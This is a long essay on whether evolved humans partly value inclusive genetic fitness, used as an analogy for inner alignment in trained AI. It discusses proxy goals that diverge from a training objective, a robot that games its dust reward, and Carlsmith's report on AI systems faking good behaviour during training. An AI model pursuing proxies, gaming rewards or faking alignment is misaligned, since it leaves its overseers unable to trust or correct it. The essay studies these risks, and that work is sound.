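# Do evolved agents partly internalize their outer objective?

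## Natural selection as an optimizer, and the dispute about its products

Natural selection is the process by which a gene variant becomes more common over the generations when its effects lead to more copies of itself, for example by helping its bearers reproduce. Nobody steers the process, and it has no foresight. Its products still look designed for a single aim, since eyes, wings and parental care all exist because the genes behind them left more copies than other variants did.

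Humans are unusual among the products of natural selection because a person can learn how selection works, figure out which choices would spread his or her genes, and then decline to make them. How much people care about genetic success, if at all, is a question for psychology and biology. It now also matters to AI safety, because training an AI system resembles natural selection in one respect, which is that both are blind procedures that keep whatever scores well. Some researchers argue from the human example that we should expect such procedures to produce minds that do not want what the procedure selected for. Others think that what humans want matches what selection favored fairly well.

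### What selection favors

The rule that selection favors whoever has the most offspring is nearly right, but it leaves a good deal of animal behavior unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes vervet monkeys that give alarm calls when a predator appears, which draws attention to the caller and raises its own risk of attack. Worker ants and bees have no offspring at all and spend their lives tending the queen's. If only an animal's own offspring counted, genes for such behavior should die out.

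They persist because relatives share genes. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. Let *c* be the cost of an act to the animal that performs it and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in expected offspring. Let *r* be their relatedness, which in the simplest case is the probability that the two carry copies of the same gene from a common ancestor. A gene for helping spreads when

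*rb* > *c*

or, in words, when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule. The value of *r* is 1/2 between parent and child or between full siblings, 1/4 between grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 between first cousins.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had illustrated the idea with numbers nine years earlier, in a passage the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes in *Relatedness and altruism*. In the example, a gene makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning themselves. If rescuer and child have the same reproductive prospects, the cost is 0.1 and the benefit is 1. The value of *rb* is then 0.5 for the rescuer's own child or sibling, 0.25 for a nephew, and 0.125 for a first cousin, which is only slightly more than the cost. For a first cousin once removed, *r* is 1/16, so *rb* is about 0.06, and on average the gene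 loses more copies than it saves.

Selection tends to increase a quantity that Hamilton called inclusive fitness. It is an organism's own reproduction, minus whatever part is due to help or harm from others, plus the organism's effects on everyone else's reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. A woman who enables her sister to raise two extra children adds as much to her own inclusive fitness as she would by having one more child herself. Merely having a prolific sister adds nothing, because only the woman's own effects count. Raising an unrelated adopted child also adds nothing, at least directly.

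Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, argues that inclusive fitness makes sense as a property of a single organism only if individuals' effects on one another's reproduction add up. Real populations probably never meet that condition exactly, though they come close when selection is weak in a particular way. The claim that selection maximizes inclusive fitness is therefore a good approximation rather than an exact law.

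### Why a trait evolved, and what the animal wants

Biologists distinguish proximate explanations from evolutionary ones, a distinction that *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) traces to the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces a behavior, such as hormones, nerves, learning or desires. An evolutionary explanation describes why animals with that mechanism came to exist. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* retells Mayr's example of a warbler that left his porch in New Hampshire one late-August night and flew south. It migrated because its ancestors had inherited the same tendency and had reproduced successfully. Explaining the flight doesn't require assuming that the warbler has reproduction, or anything else, as a goal.

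Haldane made the same point about people. He wrote that he had twice pulled possibly drowning swimmers from the water without having time to calculate kinship, and that Palaeolithic men had not made such calculations either.

Long-tailed tits, small woodland birds, show how much the two explanations can differ. Predators destroy most of their nests, and when a pair loses its brood late in the season, one of the birds (usually the male) may go and feed the chicks at another nest. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used long-term records from a valley in Sheffield to test whether this behavior fits Hamilton's rule. They estimated that helping lowers a bird's chance of surviving to the next season by 23 percentage points. But each helper also raises the chance that a male chick from the brood will join the local breeding population by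 about 6 points, broods are large, and helpers have an average relatedness of 0.16 to the chicks they feed. Measured in the same units, the benefit exceeded the cost by about two thirds.

Helping therefore spreads the helper's genes, and the birds seem to decide whom to help largely by voice. *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird* (Morinay, Woodward et al., 2025) reviews three decades of work on the species and reports that the birds distinguish kin from strangers by calls, which they learn in the nest from the adults that feed them. Around 30% of helpers feed unrelated young. Researchers have found no benefit to those helpers, and the strangers they assist sound as much like them as their relatives do, so the most likely explanation is mistaken identity. Calls are probably not the only cue, since helpers also work harder for closer kin whether or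 not the calls are more alike, which suggests a further cue such as smell. A gene for helping relatives can evidently spread among animals that have no concept of relatedness, provided that the cues they respond to usually pick out relatives. Cuckoos exploit a similar reliance on cues in other birds, which feed whatever chick is in their nest.

Knowing why a human desire evolved does not settle what it is a desire for, which only evidence about people can do. Selection explains why parents love their children, but this does not mean that parents secretly want copies of their genes and use love as a cover. The explanation does not rule out such a want either, since selection could in principle have produced an animal that wants descendants for their own sake, so long as the wanting led to more of them.

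### Outer objectives and proxies

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of much of the vocabulary for discussing this in AI. In machine learning, engineers choose a score and run a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until the score is high. They do not write the system's behavior by hand. The result is usually a collection of useful reflexes, but it could also be a system that searches for ways to reach goals of its own. There are then two optimizers: the training procedure, which selects for the score, and the trained system, which pursues whatever goal it ended up with.

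Hubinger and colleagues call the score the base objective. A plainer name is the outer objective, meaning the quantity that an optimizing process selects for, whether or not the things it produces have it as a goal. The trained system's own goal may differ from the outer objective, because the training procedure scores the system's behavior and has no direct access to its goal. Two systems with different goals get identical scores if they behave identically during training.

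Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that wants to reach doors and one that wants to reach red things perform equally well, and their rewards don't distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent still finds the door, while the second goes just as skillfully to the red objects. Redness is a proxy, something an agent values that went along with the outer objective in the conditions where the agent was shaped. The change of maze is a distribution shift, a move from those conditions to different ones, and it reveals the difference between the agents.

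Inner alignment is the match between an agent's goals and the objective that training selected for. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from outer alignment, the match between that objective and what the engineers intended. A system can lack either one. The argument about humans concerns only inner alignment, because no engineer chose the objective of natural selection.

In the biological analogy, natural selection is the training procedure, inclusive fitness is the outer objective, and the human brain is the trained system with goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues list food, resources, community and mating among the proxies that humans care about. They write that people tend not to explicitly value the objective itself, "at least in terms of caring about their alleles' frequency in the population" (alleles are gene variants). They give the decision not to have children as a possible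 example of behavior that serves human goals but does poorly on inclusive fitness.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" makes only a modest claim for its comparison between natural selection and an optimizer. In a footnote, Hubinger et al. call it "an evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny, although they add that it is, to some extent, a proof that an optimizer can produce agents whose goals differ from its own objective. Natural selection also fits their definition of an optimizer only loosely. They define one as a system that searches for options scoring well on an objective stored explicitly inside it, and no formula for fitness is stored anywhere in nature. Later writers have relied on the analogy considerably more.

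### The standard claim, and a challenge to it

The best-known version is point 16 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, which Yudkowsky (2022) posted on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness," he writes, and he concludes that optimizing from outside, even on "a very exact, very simple loss function" (a training score in which lower is better), fails to produce a mind that optimizes for the same thing. He says this happened in the only case we know about, and he thinks there are deep theoretical reasons to expect it again, because the first workable solutions a limited search finds will not be the ones that have internalized the objective. He considers this point enough by itself to defeat any plan that relies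 on training to produce *perfect* inner alignment.

In two other items on the list, Yudkowsky says that human behavior still matched reproductive fitness after people began farming. The match broke late and quickly, with a burst of technology that included contraception. In his account, human abilities extended far enough to reach the Moon, but human motives stopped tracking fitness very well.

It is hard to dispute that people do not *explicitly* pursue inclusive fitness, because the concept dates from 1964 and hardly anyone has made it a life goal since. The claim that human motives have diverged widely from reproduction is stronger, and it depends on what people do now that they can choose whether to have children.

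*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a forum post from the same year, questions the bolder statement. It argues that the familiar cautionary tale, in which sex feels good and used to lead to children until humans invented condoms and kept the pleasure without the reproduction, is half the story. According to the post, a surprising number of people who could keep having protected sex indefinitely stop using protection because they want children. Most people "want to have kids, not just have sex", and they accept the pain and expense of bearing and raising them. Many will even go through in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb.

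IVF is a well-chosen case because it lets people have children without sex, so a desire for sex can't explain why they use it. The use of contraception suggests that this desire was only ever a proxy. But with IVF, people use a technology their ancestors lacked to get something very near the outcome that selection favored, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the cautionary tale.

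Other parts of the post are less rigorous. It gives no figures for how many people would use IVF. It also conflates two puzzles, why humans seem so well matched to the spread of their genes and why they are so kind. It counts adoption and charity as examples of kindness, while conceding that kindness can work against the spread of one's genes. Readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that nearly all men ignore sperm donation, an easy way to have hundreds of offspring. The post had already raised the possibility that human desires have a ceiling, so that sixteen descendants feel no better than three.

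A couple at a fertility clinic want a baby, which is not obviously the same as wanting their genes to spread. For most of human history, people who wanted a child to raise would mostly have ended up raising their own, so this desire could also be a proxy for the outer objective. It would be a closer proxy than the desire for sex, and new technology has so far done less to separate it from that objective. Alternatively, selection may have put something very like its own objective into human minds, as one desire among many. Neither Yudkowsky's point 16 nor the reply to it distinguishes these possibilities.

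## What it would mean to value the objective itself

People who argue about whether humans value natural selection's objective often have different objectives in mind. Some mean the total number of copies of a gene. Others mean its relative frequency, which is its share of the gene pool compared with rival variants, and a few mean the survival of the species. The three usually rise and fall together, so it is easy to use evidence about one to argue for another. The comments on Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), a forum post that defends humanity's evolutionary record, include an example in which the three diverge completely.

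### Copies, shares and survival

The example has two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy of A makes every animal in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects, making its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers while each copy makes every animal in the species reproduce slightly more.

Suppose 1,000 animals reproduce by copying themselves, and each leaves one offspring on average when neither gene is present. Let *p* be the fraction of animals that carry gene A. A carrier leaves 1.1 − 0.3*p* offspring, and a non-carrier leaves 1 − 0.3*p*. For gene B the signs are reversed. If *p* is now the fraction that carry B, a carrier leaves 0.9 + 0.3*p* offspring and a non-carrier leaves 1 + 0.3*p*.

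| Gene | Carriers at the start | Carriers one generation later | Population one generation later | Change in carriers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 107 | 980 | 10% to 10.9% |
| A | 500 | 475 | 900 | 50% to 52.8% |
| B | 100 | 93 | 1,020 | 10% to 9.1% |
| B | 500 | 525 | 1,100 | 50% to 47.7% |

When half the population carries A, the number of copies of A falls, but its share rises because the rival variant is declining faster. When half the population carries B, the number of copies of B rises, but B will still eventually disappear. Once every animal carries A, each leaves 0.8 offspring, and the population shrinks by a fifth per generation until it dies out. A population of only B carriers would grow by a fifth per generation, but it would not last, because a single non-carrier born into it would leave 1.3 offspring while each carrier left 1.2.

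So selection raises a gene's relative frequency, even when this reduces the number of copies and kills off the species. This result assumes that each gene's side effects fall on everyone equally. If gene B's benefits went mostly to other carriers, as they might in an animal that lives among its relatives, selection could favor it under Hamilton's rule.

Geneticists have made something close to gene A. *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes an engineered gene for malaria mosquitoes that copies itself onto the matching chromosome. A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to half its offspring, but male carriers passed this gene to about 96% of their offspring and female carriers to about 99%. Females with two copies cannot bite and lay no eggs. The researchers set up two cages of 600 mosquitoes,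 with the gene at a starting frequency of 12.5%. It reached 100% in the seventh generation in one cage and in the eleventh in the other, and in both cages the next generation produced no eggs. *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* reports that the same kind of gene wiped out populations within a year under more natural conditions.

Engineers designed that gene, so the experiment doesn't show how often such genes arise naturally. Yudkowsky's *Evolving to Extinction* (2007) uses a more everyday example, the ratio of boys to girls. Suppose each mother in one group has two sons and two daughters, and each mother in another has one son and three daughters. The second group will have 50% more grandchildren, since one male can father many young. If selection worked for the good of the group, we would expect a large surplus of girls. But every child has exactly one father,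 so when males are rare, each has more children on average, and a mother who bears sons tends to have more grandchildren than her neighbors. That advantage disappears only when parents invest equally in the two sexes. Human births are split roughly evenly, which suggests that in our species competition between individuals has easily outweighed competition between groups.

### Whether human numbers count as success

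Cannell thinks the choice of measure hardly matters, because humans do well on any reasonable one. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. On this view, the test of alignment is whether the species flourishes or dies out, so it doesn't matter that many individuals fail to reproduce or that few think about genes. If intelligence tended to make species lose interest in breeding, we might find ruins left by clever dinosaurs or elephants that had died out as a result, but nobody has.

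The frequency measure, however, can't score the species as a whole. The shares of all the variants of a gene add up to 100% whether there are ten thousand humans or eight billion, so population growth doesn't raise the average. Only particular genes, or the people who carry them, can do well or badly. One critic in the comments calls Cannell's argument a "retcon", a rewriting of the story after the fact. If we could pick out a striking result of a large search and then declare that the search was for that result all along, nothing could count as misaligned.

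Cannell replies that selection also operates on groups and species, so a gene like A may fail in the long run by being too successful, and that organisms have evolved defenses against genes that spread at their expense. This is partly right. A gene that wipes out its own population dies out with it, and *Evolving to Extinction* mentions speculation that competition between groups of mice has held back a gene that makes its carriers father only sons. But species die out and split far less often than individuals breed, so there have been few rounds of selection among species to build anything as intricate as a brain. The even sex ratio also suggests that selection among species is weaker than selection within the group when the two conflict.

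Even if we accepted population size as the objective, it would tell us little about what people want. A commenter who proposed measuring success by total body mass noted that only cattle beat humans, because we breed them for food. Their success by that measure doesn't suggest that cattle have come to care about spreading their genes. The lack of ruins from other technological species is also weak evidence. We know of one species that developed advanced technology, and we would also expect to find no others if such species were simply rare, a possibility Cannell raises in the comments.

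A related argument in the same debate is that natural selection favors anything that persists, including organisms, ideas and tools, rather than genes in particular. Humans may settle other planets and last for an extremely long time, and they would then be doing remarkably well at what selection made them for. Critics answered that this is group selection again, with "existence" in place of "the good of the species". Such a broad objective is also very hard to fail, because everything we see has met it so far. And surviving and expanding are useful for nearly any goal, so doing both would not show that a species valued existence for its own sake.

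### Whether selection has an objective at all

A more skeptical view is that there was never an objective for humans to adopt or reject, since fitness only measures how strongly selection favors a trait. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets every pale one breed but only half of the dark ones. The pale moths have twice the fitness of the dark ones, but it would be odd to say the breeder is breeding for fitness rather than paleness. The difference in fitness only measures how strictly the breeder selects for paleness. Something similar happened without a breeder in industrial England. Selection favored dark peppered moths when soot blackened the trees and birds found pale moths more easily, then favored pale ones again when the air became cleaner. In the same way, selection may have favored several separate human desires, such as those for sex, status and children. People still have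 these desires, so on this view they are still doing what selection shaped them to do.

Mathematical biology gives this view some support. The geneticist R. A. Fisher proved a theorem that seemed to imply that a population's average fitness must rise. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* describes later work that found cases where average fitness falls, including cases where a trait's value depends on how common it is. Gene A is such a case, since the average number of offspring drops as the gene spreads.

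Selection has no target written down anywhere, but it also lacks the breeder's separate preference for paleness, which doesn't depend on how many young the moths have. In the wild, only differences in reproduction determine which traits are favored, so all the favored traits share a feature beyond the label, which is that they made the genes behind them more frequent. Biologists can use that feature to make predictions about traits they haven't studied yet, as they did with sex ratios and with birds that help at relatives' nests, whereas they couldn't do so from a list of the separate traits that selection happened to favor.

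For a whole organism, the best candidate for that common feature is inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen (2019) write in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that most biologists who study the design of organisms agree that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. They accept, though, that other quantities correctly predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. Birch is more doubtful. He thinks that how close organisms come to the optimum depends on factors like how stable their environment is and how a trait's genes are arranged, and that we should not assume they come close.

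Biologists still disagree about how to define inclusive fitness. Some have recently proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which also credits an individual with the help it receives. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) reply that this counts the same offspring twice, once for the helper and once for the one helped. They defend inclusive fitness as a quantity that an individual controls through its own actions and that selection tends to increase.

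These disputes make little difference to what a person who valued the objective would do. Nobody's family is large enough to noticeably change the size of the human population, so a person who wanted more copies of their genes would make the same choices as a person who wanted a larger share of the gene pool. Both would want more children, nieces and nephews than they would otherwise have. The definitions would lead to different choices only for someone who could affect the whole species, for instance by causing or preventing its extinction.

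### Knowing the objective and wanting it

A biologist can understand inclusive fitness perfectly without wanting to increase her own. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI systems. Training may build the outer objective into what a system wants, which they call internalization, or the system may only learn about the objective as a fact about the world. In the second case, it can predict what will score well without caring about the score. They also describe a mixed case, in which the system learns what the objective is and its goal "points to" that knowledge, so it wants whatever the objective turns out to be.

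A woman who had internalized the objective would want her genes to spread much as hungry people want food, without needing a theory. If her goal only pointed to the objective, she would want to do whatever natural selection favors, so reading Hamilton's papers would change her plans. If she merely knew about the objective, she might find the papers interesting without changing her plans.

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, Carlsmith (2023) doubts that internalizing an objective is clearly distinct from pointing to it. That seems fair, because wanting anything requires some way of representing it. The distinction between wanting the objective and merely knowing about it is much clearer, and the question about humans depends on that distinction.

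An agent's representation of the objective may not need to be exact for the agent to value it. No one before 1964 could have wanted to maximize inclusive fitness under that description. Cannell considers this a quibble, citing an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, which seems close enough to count. People wanted water long before they knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and a nobleman who cared about his "blood" may have had a rough idea of the right thing. His wording matters less than what he would have accepted as a substitute. If he would have been just as pleased with an adopted heir who carried on the family name, then he cared about the name.

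Someone can also want descendants terminally, meaning for their own sake, or instrumentally, meaning for what they bring. A farmer who wants sons to help with the harvest values them instrumentally, at least at first, and so does a king who wants an heir to keep rivals off the throne. Most parents plainly value their children terminally.

Carlsmith imagines that human technology stays as it is today while selection continues for vastly longer than it has so far, and asks what sort of people would come to dominate. They might value genetic success itself. They might value something closely correlated with it, such as having as many children as possible, and never think about genes. Or they might have quite different long-term aims and spread their genes only to gain power for those aims. From outside, the three populations could look much the same, with very large families.

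All three of Carlsmith's populations pursue reproduction single-mindedly, which hardly anyone does now. But a desire for genetic success could also be one terminal value among many, competing with comfort, friendship and work. This is what partial internalization means, and it is much harder to rule out than the claim that genetic success is people's only value. If someone uses contraception for ten years, has two children and then takes up painting, her choices show that she cares about things other than reproduction, but she may also value reproduction for its own sake.

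A desire can be for the right thing and still differ from selection's objective in how strong it is or in whether it can be satisfied. An eighth surviving child adds as much to inclusive fitness as the first did, provided that it reduces nobody else's prospects. If a person longs for a child, has two and feels finished, her desire differs from selection's objective because it can be satisfied, even if the children's genes were part of what she wanted. So we have to ask what people want, how strongly they want it compared with other things, and whether they stop wanting more of it.

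### A ladder of desires

"Wanting children" covers several desires, some closer to the objective than others. *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary animal at each end of this range. One has a simple urge to mate with anything that has a red dot on it, and the other has a drive to maximize its inclusive fitness and a brain big enough to work out how. The post suggests that humans have ended up with something in between. The table lists desires across the range, each closer to the objective than the one above it.

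| What the person wants | What would satisfy this desire but not the next one |
|---|---|
| Sex | Sex with contraception |
| Babies to care for | Looking after other people's babies |
| Children of one's own | An adopted child, or one conceived with a donor's egg or sperm |
| Genetically related children | Two biological children and no more |
| Many descendants | A huge family, with no interest in whether one's siblings have children |
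| Gene copies | (nothing lies beyond this one) |

Someone with the last desire would care about relatives' children in proportion to relatedness, and would not think it especially important to raise or even meet the children who carried his genes. He would value a child conceived from his sperm and raised by strangers just as much as a son he had brought up, if the two had equal prospects of reproducing.

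The first three desires are proxies, since satisfying them usually gave our ancestors genetically related children as well. The last two would clearly count as internalizing the objective, or something very close to it, if people held them for their own sake. The desire for genetically related children is the hard case. It can be satisfied, whereas the objective always favors more, and it leaves out other relatives such as nieces and cousins. But it includes relatedness, which distinguishes the objective from a general fondness for the young. A person has therefore partly internalized the objective if they want the genetic link for its own sake, rather than only because a child who resembles the family will please the grandparents.

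People can hold several of these desires at once, and different people may hold different ones. A reader who commented on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, writing as So8res, 2022) knows people who make all their major decisions around the number and quality of their offspring. Such people appear to be a small minority, as the reader accepts. An answer about humans in general has to describe what is typical and should leave room for exceptions.

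### Two tests

In ordinary life the desires in the table are hard to tell apart because the same actions satisfy many of them. Two tests can separate them, and the maze with blue doors and stray red objects included both. The *proxy-only test* offers the agent the proxy without the objective, such as a red object that isn't a door. The *objective-only test* offers the objective without the proxy, such as a blue door. An agent that accepts the proxy alone and declines the objective alone cares about the proxy. An agent that does the opposite was pursuing the proxy as a means. If it accepts both, it values each for its own sake, as partial internalization predicts. If it declines both, it may want only the combination, or it may have to give up too much to get either one.

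The same tests can reveal instrumental motives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it discovers that it can also vacuum up the soil in a potted plant, because it cleaned floors only to get dust. Similarly, if a couple want children solely for security in old age, we should expect them to lose interest in having children once someone gives them a generous pension. Another of their robots wants to sweep dusty floors, and clean floors are a side effect. Given the chance, it will tip the dust back out so that it can sweep again. Sex with contraception resembles this second robot's behavior, because it repeats the rewarding activity but prevents the result that selection favored.

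A test can distinguish between two desires only if it satisfies one without the other. In vitro fertilization removes only sex, so it can't show which of the other desires is at work. To find out whether relatedness matters, we need cases where people have a child without relatedness, as in adoption, or relatedness without a child to raise, as in sperm donation.

Real cases are also harder to interpret than mazes. People turn things down because they are expensive, illegal, embarrassing or unfamiliar, so we learn more when someone refuses an offer that is free and easy to accept. And people may accept the objective-only offer for reasons other than the objective. A sperm donor, for example, may want the fee or want to help an infertile couple.

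### Thought experiments about genetic success

Because real cases are messy, imaginary ones can help. Soares offers several to support the claim that people do not literally maximize inclusive fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that produces the same useful behavior by calculation, such as settling in safe places with plenty of food. The offer also includes an increase in your attractiveness, in case you worry that potential mates will find you dull. Soares expects people to refuse.

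In a starker offer, you would be killed right now and replaced by an entity, made from your atoms, that would do everything possible for the inclusive fitness of your particular genes. Anyone who cared only about that fitness would consider this close to the best offer imaginable, but Soares doubts that many people would see it that way.

These refusals are good evidence against genetic success as a sole value, but much weaker evidence against partial internalization. A mother may value her own life, her husband's company and the experience of watching her children grow up, and may also want descendants for their own sake. She would turn down the replacement because it would give her more descendants but take away nearly everything else she values. To learn whether she wants descendants for their own sake at all, we would have to offer her more of them without taking away much else she values.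 One commenter imagined a similar trade, and would consider giving up visual enjoyment for ten more children with his wife, painlessly and with enough money to give them a good start. But the couple would raise these children, so his answer still doesn't separate a wish for genetic success from a wish for a large family.

In the third and more precise thought experiment, your children are going to "transition to silicon", meaning that they will live on in a form that has no DNA. Would you protest that this destroys almost everything of value? Soares thinks parents would still love children who no longer had genomes, and concludes that the love is separate from the genes. This is a proxy-only test, with the beloved child as the proxy. If parents reacted as he expects, it would show that genes are at most a small part of why they value the children they already have.

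But the silicon case starts after the attachment has formed, so it would detect only the attitude people have by then. A couple deciding whether to adopt may care a good deal about having a biological child, then love whichever child they get so much that the question stops mattering. Also, not every reader answered as Soares expected. One replied that he obviously cared whether his children had genomes and didn't regard people without them as a real possibility. Another wanted to preserve whatever the genome currently does, in whatever material.

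The thought experiment also may not remove the objective. Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, points out that our evolutionary history fits an objective that counts only genomes just as well as it fits one that counts the same information in any form. No ancestor could store its genes on a computer, so nothing in the past favored one over the other. If the silicon children kept their parents' genetic information, someone who valued genetic success could reasonably be content. Soares concedes that selection isn't coherent enough to have "wanted" either version. A cleaner experiment would specify that the children keep their personalities and memories but none of their parents' genetic information.

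Another commenter, Martin Randall, raises an objection that applies to all of these cases. He argues that announcing you would give up beauty, or your life, for your genes would hurt your reproductive prospects in our society, so a person who really maximized fitness would answer no, just like everyone else. A different commenter replies that we can ask ourselves in private, but Randall thinks that people who lie badly do better to believe what they say, so private answers might be no more reliable.

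This does not seem to justify ignoring what people tell us about themselves, since the same reasoning could dismiss testimony against almost any theory of hidden motives. But it is a good reason to look at what people do when they face a real choice and have to give something up. A secret fitness maximizer could give Soares all the expected answers, but would still have to take some of the available opportunities to have more descendants.

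## Why selection tends to install proxies, and when it might not

The evidence we should require before believing that people value genetic success depends partly on how likely selection was to produce that value. Many evolutionary psychologists think it was very unlikely. In their view, animals, including humans, carry out adaptations, which are traits that spread because they helped ancestors reproduce, and no animal works out what would be best for its genes. They call organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. For example, a woman salts her eggs because she likes salt, not because she is trying to have more grandchildren. People like salt because their ancestors needed it and couldn't always get it.

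An adaptation can respond only to what an animal can detect. The anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, gives the example of men's attraction to young women. Men cannot detect a woman's age directly, so selection could only build mechanisms that respond to visible features, perhaps skin texture, that correlated with age for a very long time. Women who use contraception now keep their pre-childbirth appearance for much longer than their ancestors did, and the mechanism cannot adjust for this.

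Drugs show how far such mechanisms can lead people from reproductive success. Symons cites a study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Some of them would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk home, all for twelve hours' supply of tobacco and cannabis. Smoking damages their health, and the men who smoke tend to be poorer, which makes it harder for them to find wives. Symons sees no reason to expect a hidden reproductive benefit, as some researchers would, because the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved in their absence. He also warns against inferring what a desire evolved to do from how many children people have today. The taste for sugar, for example, is an adaptation whether or not it currently helps anyone reproduce.

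But a desire for descendants could also be an adaptation, so we still need reasons to think that selection would produce a taste for salt more readily than a desire for descendants.

### Feedback that comes too late

In his 2007 post *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that a useful reward must be closely connected to behavior but can be only distantly connected to reproduction. His example is an animal that eats sugary food in the fall, stores the calories as fat, survives the winter, mates in the spring and has young in the summer. If its brain learned only from births, it would have to figure out which of the past year's many thousands of actions had led to them. If its brain treats sweetness as a reward, it learns within seconds.

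Births are also too rare to learn much from. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) credits the economist Arthur Robson with the point that an agent who cared only about descendants would have too small a sample to learn which foods were good for it. Someone who eats two meals a day for thirty years eats about 22,000 meals but may have only six or eight children, whose survival depends on much besides their parent's diet.

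Selection may have solved a problem with pregnancy sickness that no individual could. Symons describes the hypothesis that nausea in early pregnancy protects the embryo from toxins by making bitter and pungent foods repellent. A woman could hardly learn from experience to avoid these foods, since she would have few pregnancies, the results would come months later, and most failed pregnancies would have other causes. But over many generations, women who avoided them could leave slightly more surviving children, and the aversion could spread without anyone knowing why it helped.

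These arguments explain why brains don't use reproduction as their main teaching signal, but not why people don't start from a desire for descendants and reason about how to get them. Someone who wants children and knows she can't have them if she starves will eat, even if food gives her no pleasure. *Thou Art Godshatter* accepts that such a creature is possible in principle and explains its absence historically. Animals learned from rewards for many millions of years before any of them could plan very far ahead. When our ancestors developed that ability, they used it to get things they already found rewarding, which required much less change to the brain than replacing all their desires with a single new one.

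That history is a good reason to doubt that selection would produce a mind whose *only* goal is to have descendants, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would add a desire for descendants to older motives. Selection fairly often adds new motives, such as parental love, to old brains.

### A concept nobody had

Another explanation is that our ancestors couldn't value inclusive genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. Selection can only favor traits that vary, and if no one ever thought about the spread of their genes, people couldn't have varied in how much they cared about it. *Thou Art Godshatter* adds that the concept would have been little use without much more knowledge. Biologists have only recently understood many of the causes of reproductive success, such as the exchange of favors between unrelated animals, so an ancestor who tried to maximize fitness would probably have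 done it badly.

The obvious objection is that people have always understood what grandchildren are. Anyone in the Stone Age could have counted their surviving grandchildren, and the count would have been a much better guide to genetic success than the pleasures of eating or sex. If the lack of a concept were the only obstacle, we should expect people to be obsessed with how many grandchildren they have. Instead, many people would like a few but would be dismayed to learn they were going to have a hundred.

 

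The missing concept explains why hardly anyone longs for copies of their genes, but not why the wish for descendants is so limited and competes with so many other wishes. Perhaps a stronger wish would have achieved little, because wanting more grandchildren only helps if people can work out how to get them. Our ancestors may have been poor judges of which friendships, journeys or marriages would leave them with more descendants thirty years later.

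### What genes can attach a desire to

Genes build a brain before it has learned anything. A child later forms concepts such as "my family", and the cells that store them probably differ from one person to the next, so no gene can directly specify that those cells should trigger pleasure. Genes can more easily link pleasure to sweetness, because the nerves from the tongue run to predictable places. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that early humans couldn't perceive DNA, so an innate desire for genetic success would have needed the genome to supply the whole concept, whereas a desire for food can rely on information from the senses.

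The strongest version of this argument implies that genes can only make us want things close to the senses, such as sugar, orgasms or attractive faces. Social status seems to be a counterexample, as Eli Tyre argues in the forum post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. The signs of status vary widely between cultures and keep changing, yet people everywhere learn to recognize them. Some people follow decades-long plans to gain prestige in careers that didn't exist for our ancestors, and others work for a reputation on internet forums where they never see anyone's face.

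Tyre contrasts this with male sexual desire, which looks much more like a collection of responses to physical features. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't usually find her less attractive. After many critical replies, Tyre called the original post badly written and made a narrower claim, that selection can apparently make people use all their intelligence to pursue at least one abstract goal, even in settings very different from those of the past. Tyre added that selection did not make genetic success our sole aim, and that the example of status doesn't show that aligning AI is easy.

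In a reply to the post, a commenter who has written about the neuroscience of social instincts proposes that people find it innately rewarding when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about them. In this account, the reward starts with face-to-face cues and spreads to situations with a similar meaning, including online ones. The mechanism depends on an overlap between the concepts "I am happy" and "you are happy", and the commenter doubts that it would work for an arbitrary concept like inclusive fitness.

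Others suspect that status only looks like a precise target because we named it after the fact. If our genes had made us seek something slightly different, we would have called that "status" instead. One commenter felt no new urge to be groomed after learning that being groomed is a mark of status in some primates. Another separates several things that the post treats together. People plan ahead and use their understanding of the world to pursue status, but they also do this to have children. Nobody has shown that the various motives behind status-seeking form a single purpose, or that they aim at something we could define without first looking at what people seek.

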